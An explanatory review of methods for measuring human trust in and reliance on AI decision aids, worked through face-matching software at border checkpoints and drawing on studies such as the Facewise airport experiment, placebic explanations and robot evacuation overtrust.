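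In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original version of the scale skews ratings towards trust. An uneven mix of positive and negative statements can cause this, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. A respondent who gives every statement a 6 scores 4.3 overall, while one who gives every statement a 2 scores 3.7. With equal numbers of positive and negative statements, both would score exactly 4.

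The respondent who answers 6 to every item may also be answering sincerely. An officer could trust face-matching software with most travellers but be very wary of it with children. Her score of 4.3 would look like mild indifference, even though she holds two strong, compatible opinions.

For this reason, some researchers want to report trust and distrust separately. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, analyzed ratings by 129 students from four flight-simulator experiments. They used factor analysis, which groups statements that people answer in similar ways. The trust statements formed one group and the distrust statements another, and the two were only loosely related. The researchers conclude that a single combined score may be inappropriate.

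McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of statements, although "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both. They still averaged all 12 statements into one score, which worked well in their tests.

Trust and distrust may appear to be separate attitudes only because people respond differently to negative wording, since every distrust statement on this scale is negative and every trust statement is positive. Researchers could check by adding statements that break the pattern, such as "It is wise to double-check this system", which expresses distrust in positive words. Until this is settled, reporting both scores takes no extra work and keeps information that an average would lose.

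#### Performance, process and purpose

Another questionnaire measures trust based on each of Lee and See's three kinds of information: performance, process and purpose. Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2017) used it in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*. They adapted parts of an older 25-statement scale to measure each kind of trust. For face-matching software, the three parts would cover:

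- performance: whether the officer finds the software's results reliable;
- process: whether she feels she understands how it behaves;
- purpose: whether she has faith in it, even in cases where she cannot check the result.

An agency could act on these separate scores. Officers with low process trust might need better training, while those with low performance trust might have noticed real errors. High purpose trust is harder to interpret, because faith in results that nobody can check may be a warning sign.

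Yamani and colleagues found that the three parts did form separate groups. But overall scores on this scale were only weakly related to scores on the Jian scale, and the Jian distrust statements did not predict any of the three parts. Two questionnaires meant to measure trust in automation therefore seem to measure partly different things.

The choice of questionnaire can change a study's conclusion. In one of the four experiments, people who did three tasks at once reported more trust in an automated alarm on the Jian scale than people who did two, but the Chancey scale showed no such difference. In another experiment, only the Chancey scale showed that workload affected trust.

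Trust scores can also change when the system stays the same. In a third experiment, participants steered with a joystick while an alarm that was right 70% of the time monitored engine gauges. Trust in the alarm fell on both scales when steering became harder. A border agency that compares scores from a quiet week and a busy one could mistake the effect of long queues for a change in the software.

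#### Trust in a described system

McGrath and colleagues ran some of the most thorough tests of the Jian scale. In each of two studies, 270 people read a description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, and then rated their trust in it. Some read about a system that performed well or acted with integrity, and others about one that did not. Average trust differed between these groups by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

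However, participants had read how good the system was, so the studies show that scores respond to what people believe about a system. An officer whose software gets worse at night may have no information about the decline.

The researchers also tested a version with only three statements, because stopping to rate all 12 interrupts the work and may affect it. A short version makes it practical to measure trust repeatedly, for example before and after a software update.

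Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 questionnaire studies and found many different definitions of trust and scales for measuring it. They distinguish cognitive trust, based on evidence of competence and reliability, from affective trust, based on feelings such as emotional security. They hypothesize that cognitive trust matters more when the risks are high. In one study they reviewed, people who received no information about an AI system's performance reported more trust in it than people who did, so a developer could have raised the trust score by withholding that information.

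### What trust scores predict

McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores predicted whether people intended to use a system. In their first study, statistical models that included trust explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions, and trust was the only significant predictor. But participants had only read about the system, and they stated their intentions right after rating their trust.

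The link with behaviour is weaker. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Ratings tended to be lower among people who used the underlying evidence more and higher among those who used the AI's explanations more. A fall in such ratings could mean users have started to check the evidence.

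People's beliefs about a system can also become more accurate without changing their behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability more accurately but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

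Chancey and colleagues propose that trust affects behaviour only when people face a clear choice and some risk. On this account, an officer who must stop everyone the software flags has no such choice, so her trust in it would not affect whether she stops them. In their experiment, false alarms made people trust an alarm less, which in turn made them respond to it less often. Trust did not explain how readily they relaxed when the alarm was silent.

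A trust score alone also can't show whether trust is calibrated, because a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a system's error rate. Asking officers "How many of the next 100 matches will be right?" would give a number that the agency could compare with test results. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) excluded from their review, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, any study that compared trust with and without an explanation but lacked information on the system's capability. Such a study can show that an explanation raised trust, but not whether trust should have risen.

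### Measuring what users do

Behavioural measures are based on users' decisions. The simplest is agreement, the share of users' final answers that match the AI's. It is easy to calculate from ordinary records, but it also counts cases where users would have given the same answer without the AI.

Researchers remove those cases with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. The user answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. If the first answer differed from the advice and the final one matches it, the advice probably changed the user's mind.

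For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far the user moved. This is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

Suppose a doctor first chooses a dose of 100 mg, the software recommends 60 mg, and she settles on 70 mg. She has moved 30 of the 40 mg between her estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The measure can't be calculated if her first estimate equals the advice. It also doesn't show whether she was right to change her dose, since the correct dose may have been 100 mg.

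#### A worked example with 200 cases

Suppose an officer takes a test with 200 pairs of photographs. For each pair, she decides whether the photographs show the same person, sees the software's answer, and then gives her final answer. When her first answer matches the software's, she keeps it.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Officer's final choice | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 115 | Keeps her answer | 115 |
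| Only the officer right | 25 | Keeps her answer in 10, switches in 15 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 45 | Switches in 30, keeps her answer in 15 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 15 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

On her own, the officer is right in 140 cases (70%), and the AI is right in 160 (80%). Her final answers are right in 155 (77.5%). The AI has improved her accuracy, but she would have done better by always accepting its answer.

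Her final answers agree with the AI's in 175 cases, or 87.5%, but this figure overstates her reliance because she had already given the same answer herself in 130 of them. The effect of the advice can be seen only in the 70 cases where she first disagreed with the AI. She switched to the AI's answer in 45 of those, a switching rate of 64%.

Neither agreement nor switching takes account of whether the advice was right. Two other measures do:

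$$\text{relative AI reliance (RAIR)}=\frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases where only the AI was right}}=\frac{30}{45}=0.67$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance (RSR)}=\frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{cases where only the user was right}}=\frac{10}{25}=0.40$$

A perfect user would score 1 on both. This officer accepts two-thirds of the advice that would correct her mistakes, but she gives up 60% of her right answers when the AI contradicts them.

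Researchers need to report both RAIR and RSR because a change that improves one can harm the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The sizes of both effects were very uncertain, and the confidence interval for the gain in RAIR ran from 0.3% to 32.9%.

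#### Different ways to count over-reliance

The most direct formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance are:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{all wrong advice}}\qquad\text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}$$

The officer's final answer matched the AI's in 30 of the 40 cases where the AI was wrong, so her over-reliance is 75%. She rejected 15 of the AI's 160 right answers, so her under-reliance is 9%.

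Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance another way, as the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the advice. For the officer, that is 15 out of 70, or 21%. They define under-reliance as the share of initial disagreements in which the user rejected right advice. She did this 15 times, so the figure is also 21%. Her over-reliance would be 60% if it were measured only over the cases where she alone was right.

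The same behaviour by the officer gives 75%, 60% or 21%, depending on which cases are counted. A hospital or police force comparing two published figures, or two suppliers' claims, therefore has to check which cases each figure includes.

#### Why the first answer changes the test

In the judge-advisor system, people answer before they see the advice, which is unlike most real work. A border officer usually sees the photographs and the word "match" together, and has no time to record an opinion first. Answering first was also one of the designs that, taken together, reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A test that requires a first answer may therefore make officers look more careful than they are at the gate.

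Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. However, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) question whether the groups performed equally well, because the best score each group could have achieved was different.

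An agency could avoid the problem by giving some officers only the photographs and others the photographs and the software's answer together. This would show how the software changes accuracy on average, under conditions closer to real work. It would not show which officers changed their minds or in which cases, so it could not produce an exact RAIR or RSR. Using both kinds of test on the same set of photographs would show how much the first answer matters.

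### Telling right advice from wrong

The officer's RAIR would rise if she got better at recognising good advice, but also if she followed more advice, good or bad. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed partly to study radar operators, separates these two explanations. An operator who reports every faint spot on the screen will find more aircraft without being any better at telling aircraft from other spots.

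The theory uses two quantities. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The criterion is the general readiness to follow advice. Researchers calculate both from *H*, the share of right advice that the user follows, and *F*, the share of wrong advice that she follows:

$$\text{sensitivity}=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\text{criterion}=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the user follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion means the user leans towards following advice.

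For the 70 disagreements, *H* is the officer's RAIR, 0.67, and *F* is 1 minus her RSR, or 0.60. Her sensitivity is 0.43 − 0.25, or about 0.18, so she can barely tell when she should follow the software. Her criterion is about −0.34, which means she is fairly willing to follow it.

The table compares her with two other invented officers who take the same test and give the same first answers.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity | Final agreement with AI | Final accuracy |
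|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 30 of 45 | 15 of 25 | 0.18 | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| More willing officer | 38 of 45 | 20 of 25 | 0.17 | 94% | 79% |
| More discerning officer | 38 of 45 | 7 of 25 | 1.60 | 87.5% | 85.5% |

The more willing officer is no better than the first at judging advice, but she is slightly more accurate because the AI is right in most disagreements. If the AI became worse, her readiness to follow it would start to reduce her accuracy. The more discerning officer makes 16 fewer mistakes than the first, but we could not see this difference from a record of agreement because both agree with the AI exactly as often.

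This distinction helps explain why explanations can raise average scores without protecting people from errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. A change of criterion would produce this pattern, although the experiment may have missed a small gain in sensitivity. In the face-pair experiment by Howard and colleagues, the labels also shifted the criterion for saying "same person" but did not change sensitivity.

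Sensitivity is hard to measure precisely. With 45 disagreements in which the AI is right and 25 in which it is wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the first officer's sensitivity runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the test can't establish that she can tell good advice from bad. At a real checkpoint, she might correctly disagree with the software only once in 500 travellers, so collecting 25 such cases would take about 12,500 travellers. An agency would have to add errors deliberately or combine results from many officers, and a combined figure could hide one officer who accepts all the software's advice.

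### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

Guo and colleagues separate two similar problems, but measure them by how much each one lowers performance. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. The officer in the 200-case example is less accurate than the AI alone, which suggests she should follow it more, but she also followed wrong advice in 15 of the 25 cases where she had been right, which suggests she should follow it less.

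Their method starts with the reliance level, which is how often the user ends up with the AI's answer after an initial disagreement. For the officer, this is 45 out of 70, or 64%. It then compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always using the person's first answer and always using the AI's. Here it is 80%.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers as well as the available information allows. If that information always reveals who is right, the benchmark is 92.5%.
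- The restricted benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the officer does. It is also 92.5%, because the AI really was right in 45 of the 70 disagreements.
- The actual score is 77.5%.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the person and the AI could add, here 12.5 points. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

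$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{\text{benchmark}-\text{restricted benchmark}}{\text{benchmark}-\text{baseline}}=\frac{92.5-92.5}{12.5}=0$$

$$\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{\text{restricted benchmark}-\text{actual score}}{\text{benchmark}-\text{baseline}}=\frac{92.5-77.5}{12.5}=1.2$$

The officer followed the AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases. She needs help recognising which advice is wrong, such as a warning about old photographs. Telling her to trust the AI more or less would not fix the problem. Her discrimination loss is greater than 1 because she did worse than the baseline.

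This diagnosis depends on the benchmark. If nothing in the photographs could have shown her who was right, even an ideal decision-maker would have followed the AI every time and scored 80%. By that standard, the officer followed it too rarely. Switching in 45 disagreements chosen at random would have given her an average score of 76.4%, about one point below her actual score. Guo and colleagues account for this uncertainty by calculating an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. The upper limit assumes that the details of each case reveal the answer, while the lower limit is based on what someone could learn from groups of similar cases.

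They applied the method to the law school questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI in the wrong cases. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. Guo and colleagues therefore consider the experiment poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. They also found that discrimination loss was smaller when people learned the AI's accuracy than when they saw heat maps, but reliance loss was similar.

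Another advantage of this method is that its scores can weight mistakes differently. An agency could count letting an impostor through as ten times worse than delaying an innocent traveller, whereas RAIR and RSR would treat the two mistakes alike.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers are far from agreeing on how to measure appropriate reliance, as a review by Raees and Papangelis shows. From 729 search results, they selected 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour. Ten experiments took what the reviewers call the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

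- The traditional view compares only the advice with the final answer.
- The appropriateness view also uses the first answer and counts only initial disagreements. It is the source of RAIR and RSR.
- The dominance view asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision, and covers cases of initial agreement as well.

The views differ most clearly on the 15 cases where the officer and the AI were both wrong. The traditional view counts these as over-reliance. The appropriateness view excludes them because the officer made the mistakes before she saw the advice. The dominance view classifies them as "detrimental reliance".

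When a user replaces a wrong answer with the AI's correct one, the outcome is called "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. A reader who saw only the second term could think the outcome was a failure.

An agency should leave out the 15 shared mistakes when it measures whether the software misleads officers, but it must include them when it counts how many impostors get through. An impostor whom both the officer and the software miss still enters the country.

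The most common measure in the review was final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies used. Accuracy matters to anyone who depends on the decision, but accuracy alone would rank the more willing officer above the first and would not show that neither can judge the advice.

The studies also provide little evidence about professionals. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, and only two involved people with experience in the field or with AI. Seven used simulated AI. Most measured separate decisions rather than how reliance changes as people get used to a system. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer, so the measures may not suit a system that writes an intelligence summary, parts of which could be right, wrong or merely unhelpful. Wischnewski and colleagues found a similar gap in research on trust. Of the 96 publications they reviewed, none reported a field study, and only eight of the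 laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts.

### Eye tracking and other physical signals

An eye tracker can record whether an officer looks at both photographs before she accepts a match, and for how long. It doesn't interrupt her or depend on her memory or honesty. The record is most informative when she doesn't look, because an officer who never glances at the passport photograph can't have compared it with the traveller's face. When she does look, the record doesn't show whether she is checking carefully or thinking about something else.

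Researchers have also used heart rate, sweat on the skin and brain activity as signs of trust or mental effort. These signals do not measure trust directly. An officer's pulse may rise because she doubts a match, because the traveller is shouting or because she has just climbed the stairs, so researchers need a setting in which little else changes. They also need a baseline for each person, because normal readings differ.

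At a checkpoint, glasses and head movements can disturb an eye tracker, and officers who know that their employer is recording their eyes or pulse may behave differently or object. Response times in the software's log are a cheaper clue to whether officers are checking matches. If an officer accepts a match three-tenths of a second after the photographs appear, she has almost certainly not compared the faces.

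## Whether trust follows robustness or comfort

An officer's trust in face-matching software can stay high for years despite a serious weakness in the software, because she may never work in the conditions that expose it. Suppose two programs are both right in 99% of cases by day, but at night one is right in 98% and the other in 80%. An officer who only works days will see the same accuracy from both. Another hundred day shifts may make her surer of the program she uses, but they give her no evidence about how it performs at night.

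A survey of day-shift officers would probably give the two programs similar trust scores, and the scores might rise each year as officers got used to the screen. A border agency that took a high score as a sign of robustness could then buy the wrong program. To interpret the score, the agency has to find out whether officers trust the software because it performs well or because they are comfortable with it.

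### A scorecard for trustworthy AI

A 2015 directive, ICD 203, sets the US intelligence community's standards for judging analysis written by people. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) describes MAST, a checklist that applies these standards to AI systems. It rates a system from poor to excellent on nine criteria. Its developers hoped it would make systems easier to understand and increase trust in their outputs.

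Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether high MAST ratings are associated with high trust. They built two versions of a face-matching system called Facewise, both using the same kind of algorithm. The basic version showed enlarged photographs and a verdict of "same" or "different". The fuller version added features designed to earn high MAST ratings.

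| Criterion | What it asks of the system | What the fuller version added |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Identify the sources and methods behind results | The origin of the training photographs, and the race and gender of the people in them |
| Uncertainty | Indicate and explain uncertainty | A confidence score, with an alert when uncertainty was too high |
| Distinguishing | Separate results from underlying data | Alerts about expired, invalid or possibly altered documents |
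| Analysis of alternatives | Assess other plausible results | Separate probabilities that the faces were the same and different |
| Customer relevance | Give users useful information and insight | Further details on request, and alerts about travellers who might need extra screening |
| Logic | Help users understand how it reached a result | An account of how it made its prediction |
| Change | Show how a result compares with earlier ones | A report on how often the officer and the system agreed |
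| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements the information allows | The confidence score, and performance on the training data |
| Visualization | Use pictures where they clarify the result | Highlights on the facial features that most affected the verdict |

None of the nine criteria directly covers how well the system performs when conditions change. The accuracy criterion comes closest, but the fuller version addressed it partly with figures from the training data, which describe familiar conditions.

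#### The airport experiment

The researchers recruited 152 security officers at three US airports and analyzed the results of 146, half of whom used one version of the system and half the other. The officers compared 80 pairs of photographs. For each pair, they gave a first judgement, saw the system's answer, and then made a final decision. To create a sense of risk, the researchers told them that a previous agent had failed at the assignment and been demoted.

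During development, the algorithm was right 95% of the time on test data. The researchers made the experiment harder by including at least 40 difficult pairs, largely from a database of siblings. On the difficult set, the algorithm was right only about 56% of the time, not much better than chance. The officers knew it could make mistakes, but nobody told them in advance how accurate it was or how hard the task would be.

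| Measure | Fuller version | Basic version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, Jian scale (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | .023 |
| Trust, Chancey scale | 4.26 | 4.00 | .188 |
| Rating on the accuracy criterion (1 to 4) | 2.82 | 2.42 | .005 |
| Share of officers' decisions that were right | 0.77 | 0.75 | .097 |
| Average response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | .010 |

Officers with the fuller version rated it higher on all nine criteria, reported more trust on the Jian scale, and considered it less risky and more beneficial. But their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The higher rating for accuracy is especially worrying because the algorithm was no better at comparing faces. Officers may have been rating the added confidence score instead of the results, since the questionnaire described the relevant features next to each question.

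The experiment gives stronger evidence that the extra information raised trust than that it left accuracy unchanged. Accuracy may have improved too, since the published averages imply a 95% confidence interval for the change from about half a percentage point worse to four and a half points better. The gain was about 0.27 standard deviations for accuracy and about 0.39 for trust.

In a second experiment, intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security used a text-summarizing system called READIT to search old news about a fictional city for signs of a terrorist threat, then wrote a 250-word report. Of the 25 recruited, 23 finished. Those with the fuller version of READIT reported more trust in it on average (5.11 against 4.42 on the Jian scale) but wrote slightly worse reports (2.82 against 3.33 out of 5). Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising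 with groups of 11 and 12.

The analysts scored the fuller version significantly higher for "purpose" trust, 4.09 against 2.77, although they could not always check its results and their reports were no better with it.

#### Whether the extra trust was justified

Salehi and colleagues call the connection between MAST and trustworthiness an open question. They did not test whether officers' trust matched the system's performance. They also used MAST both to design the two versions and to have officers rate them. They suggest that the weak algorithm and the limited range of photographs might have hidden a benefit to accuracy, and they warn that some practitioners treat high trust as proof of a trustworthy system.

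Some of the extra trust was arguably reasonable. The fuller version could detect expired documents, so officers had grounds to trust it more for the job as a whole, even though it compared faces no better. A confidence score can also justify trust if it tends to be low when the verdict is wrong, because the officer then knows which pairs to study. Officers with the fuller version spent two seconds longer on each decision, which is consistent with reading the added information.

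This argument depends on officers being able to use the information to catch errors. Overall accuracy can't show whether they did, so a future experiment should separately report how they responded to right and wrong verdicts.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives researchers a way to test whether trust is warranted, meaning that it comes from the system's own trustworthiness. The paper ties trustworthiness to a particular "contract", such as comparing photographs of adults correctly. An officer's trust in the software can therefore be warranted for adults but unwarranted for children.

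They also explain why unwarranted trust can seem to work. A company with a large budget may produce both an attractive screen and an accurate model, so across many products, users who trust attractive screens will often be right.

They distinguish two kinds of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the system reasons and finding that it reasons well. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about the system's behaviour, such as past results, test scores or the opinion of an expert who has examined it. An officer at a busy gate has little chance to gain intrinsic trust in a neural network, so she has to depend on evidence about its behaviour.

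Extrinsic trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it. The test cases must resemble the cases that users will face, and conditions must not change too much afterwards. The test behind Facewise's 95% figure met neither requirement for photographs of siblings. An officer who trusted the software because of that figure would have been relying on a real test result, but one for easier photographs.

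#### Testing the cause

Jacovi and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

1. Measure users' trust.
2. Change how trustworthy the system really is, for example by making its predictions worse or replacing it with a perfect one.
3. Measure trust again.

The more users' trust changes when a system's performance changes, the more of that trust was warranted. An agency could test this with face-matching software by secretly replacing the model with a worse one in a training room, without changing the interface. If officers' average trust then fell from 5.5 to 3.0, they were responding to performance, but if it fell only to 5.4, their trust probably had another cause.

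A small change is hard to interpret, however, if users cannot tell that the system has become worse. Officers who never learn which matches were right might give the same ratings whether they judged the system by its performance or its appearance. The agency could run the test once with feedback after each decision and once without. If trust fell only with feedback, that would suggest the officers could judge performance but lacked the evidence to do so at work.

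A short test can also miss trust that depends on other people. Suppose an officer trusts the software because an independent laboratory checks it every six months and would withdraw its approval if performance dropped. Her trust won't change during a half-hour session with a worse model, but it would fall if the laboratory reported the problem. That seems sensible for a busy officer, provided the laboratory tests the software in the conditions she works in.

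Trust under this definition also requires something to be at stake, so asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task, where they don't depend on it, doesn't measure trust. The story about the demoted agent in the Facewise experiment was meant to create such a stake, but an invented demotion is a much weaker risk than letting an impostor into the country.

### Empty explanations

One way to study comfort is to give people an explanation with almost no content, which researchers call a placebo, or "placebic", explanation. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed when she said only that she had to make copies.

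In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust, using a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as a statement that the algorithm needed her age and weight because it took them into account. The third saw real ones, which described how the app used the information to calculate her calorie needs.

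| Explanation | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Empty explanations seem to have raised trust almost as much as real ones. But with only ten people in each group, a difference as large as none versus four salads would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Everyone in the study also had a background in information technology.

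The empty explanations also contained some information. One was that the mother would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad wanted the best result for her, so they may have acted on a claim that the first group never saw. A cleaner test would have given all three groups the same claim and varied only the reason.

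Other studies show that weak explanations can also reduce trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. People could therefore trust a good system with clumsy explanations less than a worse one with fluent explanations.

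Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. If a border agency found that an overlay raised officers' trust, it could show other officers a meaningless overlay that looks similar. If trust rose just as much, that would suggest the officers were not responding to the real overlay's content.

### Following a robot that had failed

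*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with artificial smoke in which people kept following a robot after seeing it fail. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and half of the 26 participants in the main experiment saw it perform badly on the way. It led people into the wrong room and drove in circles before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

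Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot, labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, pointed to an exit at the back of the building. Participants could instead have left the way they came in, through a doorway with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it fail.

The researchers then tried other failures, bringing the total to 42 volunteers. In one version, an experimenter announced before the emergency that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Only mistakes during the emergency itself made participants question its directions.

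The result doesn't prove that the participants trusted the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have realised that they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Most were college students. Even at face value, a result of 13 out of 13 is consistent with a true rate of about 80%.

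The researchers suspected that participants saw the robot as an authority figure. If so, the label on its side and the pressure of the alarm may have influenced them more than its earlier performance. Some participants might also have thought, charitably but not absurdly, that a robot that was bad at finding a meeting room could still lead them to an exit.

In a later experiment, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) varied the robot's message in a computer simulation (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*). The robot took people to a meeting room by a roundabout route. During the emergency, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other.

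| What the robot told people | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| A request to follow | 22% |
| A request "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| A request because it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| A request because it knew the closest exit | 44% |

About 60 people saw each message, and the figure for silence comes from an earlier study. The increase from silence to "because I am a robot" was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence for a placebo effect. The increase from silence to the closest-exit message was significant. That message seemed informative, but the two exits were equally far away, so it gave people no real reason to prefer the robot's exit.

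Everyone followed the physical robot in one experiment, while 12% followed the silent on-screen robot in the other. The crowd running the other way explains part of the gap, and real smoke probably explains some too. An agency therefore can't assume that officers will behave at a real checkpoint as they do in a simulation.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent study, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), varied how answers were presented while keeping their content the same. In it, 4,927 people representative of US adults rated answers to questions on subjects such as vaccines, immigration and inflation. Including references with links raised trust by the same amount whether the references were valid or were broken or invented.

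The links gave people a way to check the answers, and people who saw them clicked more and spent more time on the results. However, the rise in trust did not depend on the quality of the references. People who trusted the AI more also clicked more but spent less time evaluating what they found. The study did not measure whether they made worse decisions as a result.

Trust fell when the display marked passages to show how certain the AI was, even when it marked high-certainty passages as well as low-certainty ones. A developer who wanted only to raise trust would therefore add references, with little regard for their quality, and hide uncertainty. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment by Mercado and colleagues, information about uncertainty helped people reject bad plans, so hiding it could lead people to accept more of them.

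Lower trust doesn't guarantee more checking, though. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust with this interface than with an ordinary one (p = .015), but their reliance did not change significantly (p = .313). The researchers suggest that learning an unfamiliar interface in limited time may have left people with little attention for editing the AI's text.

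*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found a similar gap. In the one study that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's stated trust fell modestly and their reliance fell less. Few of the studies measured behaviour after performance dropped, so the review can't establish how common this is.

There is also evidence that trust can follow performance when people are able to see it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust responded both to the accuracy researchers stated and to the accuracy people observed themselves. The lack of performance evidence at most checkpoints is therefore at least as serious a problem as users' liking for a good screen.

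### Separating reliability from presentation

An agency can test whether officers' trust follows robustness or comfort by varying the software's reliability and presentation independently. It would randomly assign each officer to one of four versions. Two versions use a robust model that keeps working in poor light and with old photographs, and two use a fragile model that does not. Within each pair, one version has a plain screen and the other has a polished one.

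Suppose the officers then rate their trust from 1 to 7, with these invented results:

| | Plain screen | Polished screen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Fragile model | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Robustness raised average trust by 0.2 (row averages of 5.0 and 4.8), while a polished screen raised it by 0.8 (column averages of 5.3 and 4.5), four times as much. An agency that chose on trust alone would therefore buy the fragile model with a polished screen (5.2) over the robust model with a plain one (4.6).

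The polished screen raised trust in both models by 0.8 points, so there is no sign here that its effect depends on reliability. If it had raised trust in the fragile model by 1.5 points but left trust in the robust one unchanged, it would have been hiding faults that officers would otherwise have noticed.

#### What the test needs

The photographs must include difficult cases. If the officers saw only clear, recent pictures taken by day, the two models would perform equally well, and the effect of reliability would be zero no matter how observant they were. The agency should also run the test with and without feedback, for the same reason as in the test of warranted trust.

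The two screens must contain the same information. The fuller version of Facewise had a confidence score and document alerts that the basic version lacked, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of useful content from the effect of a more impressive display. An agency could add useful information as a third factor, which would require eight versions instead of four.

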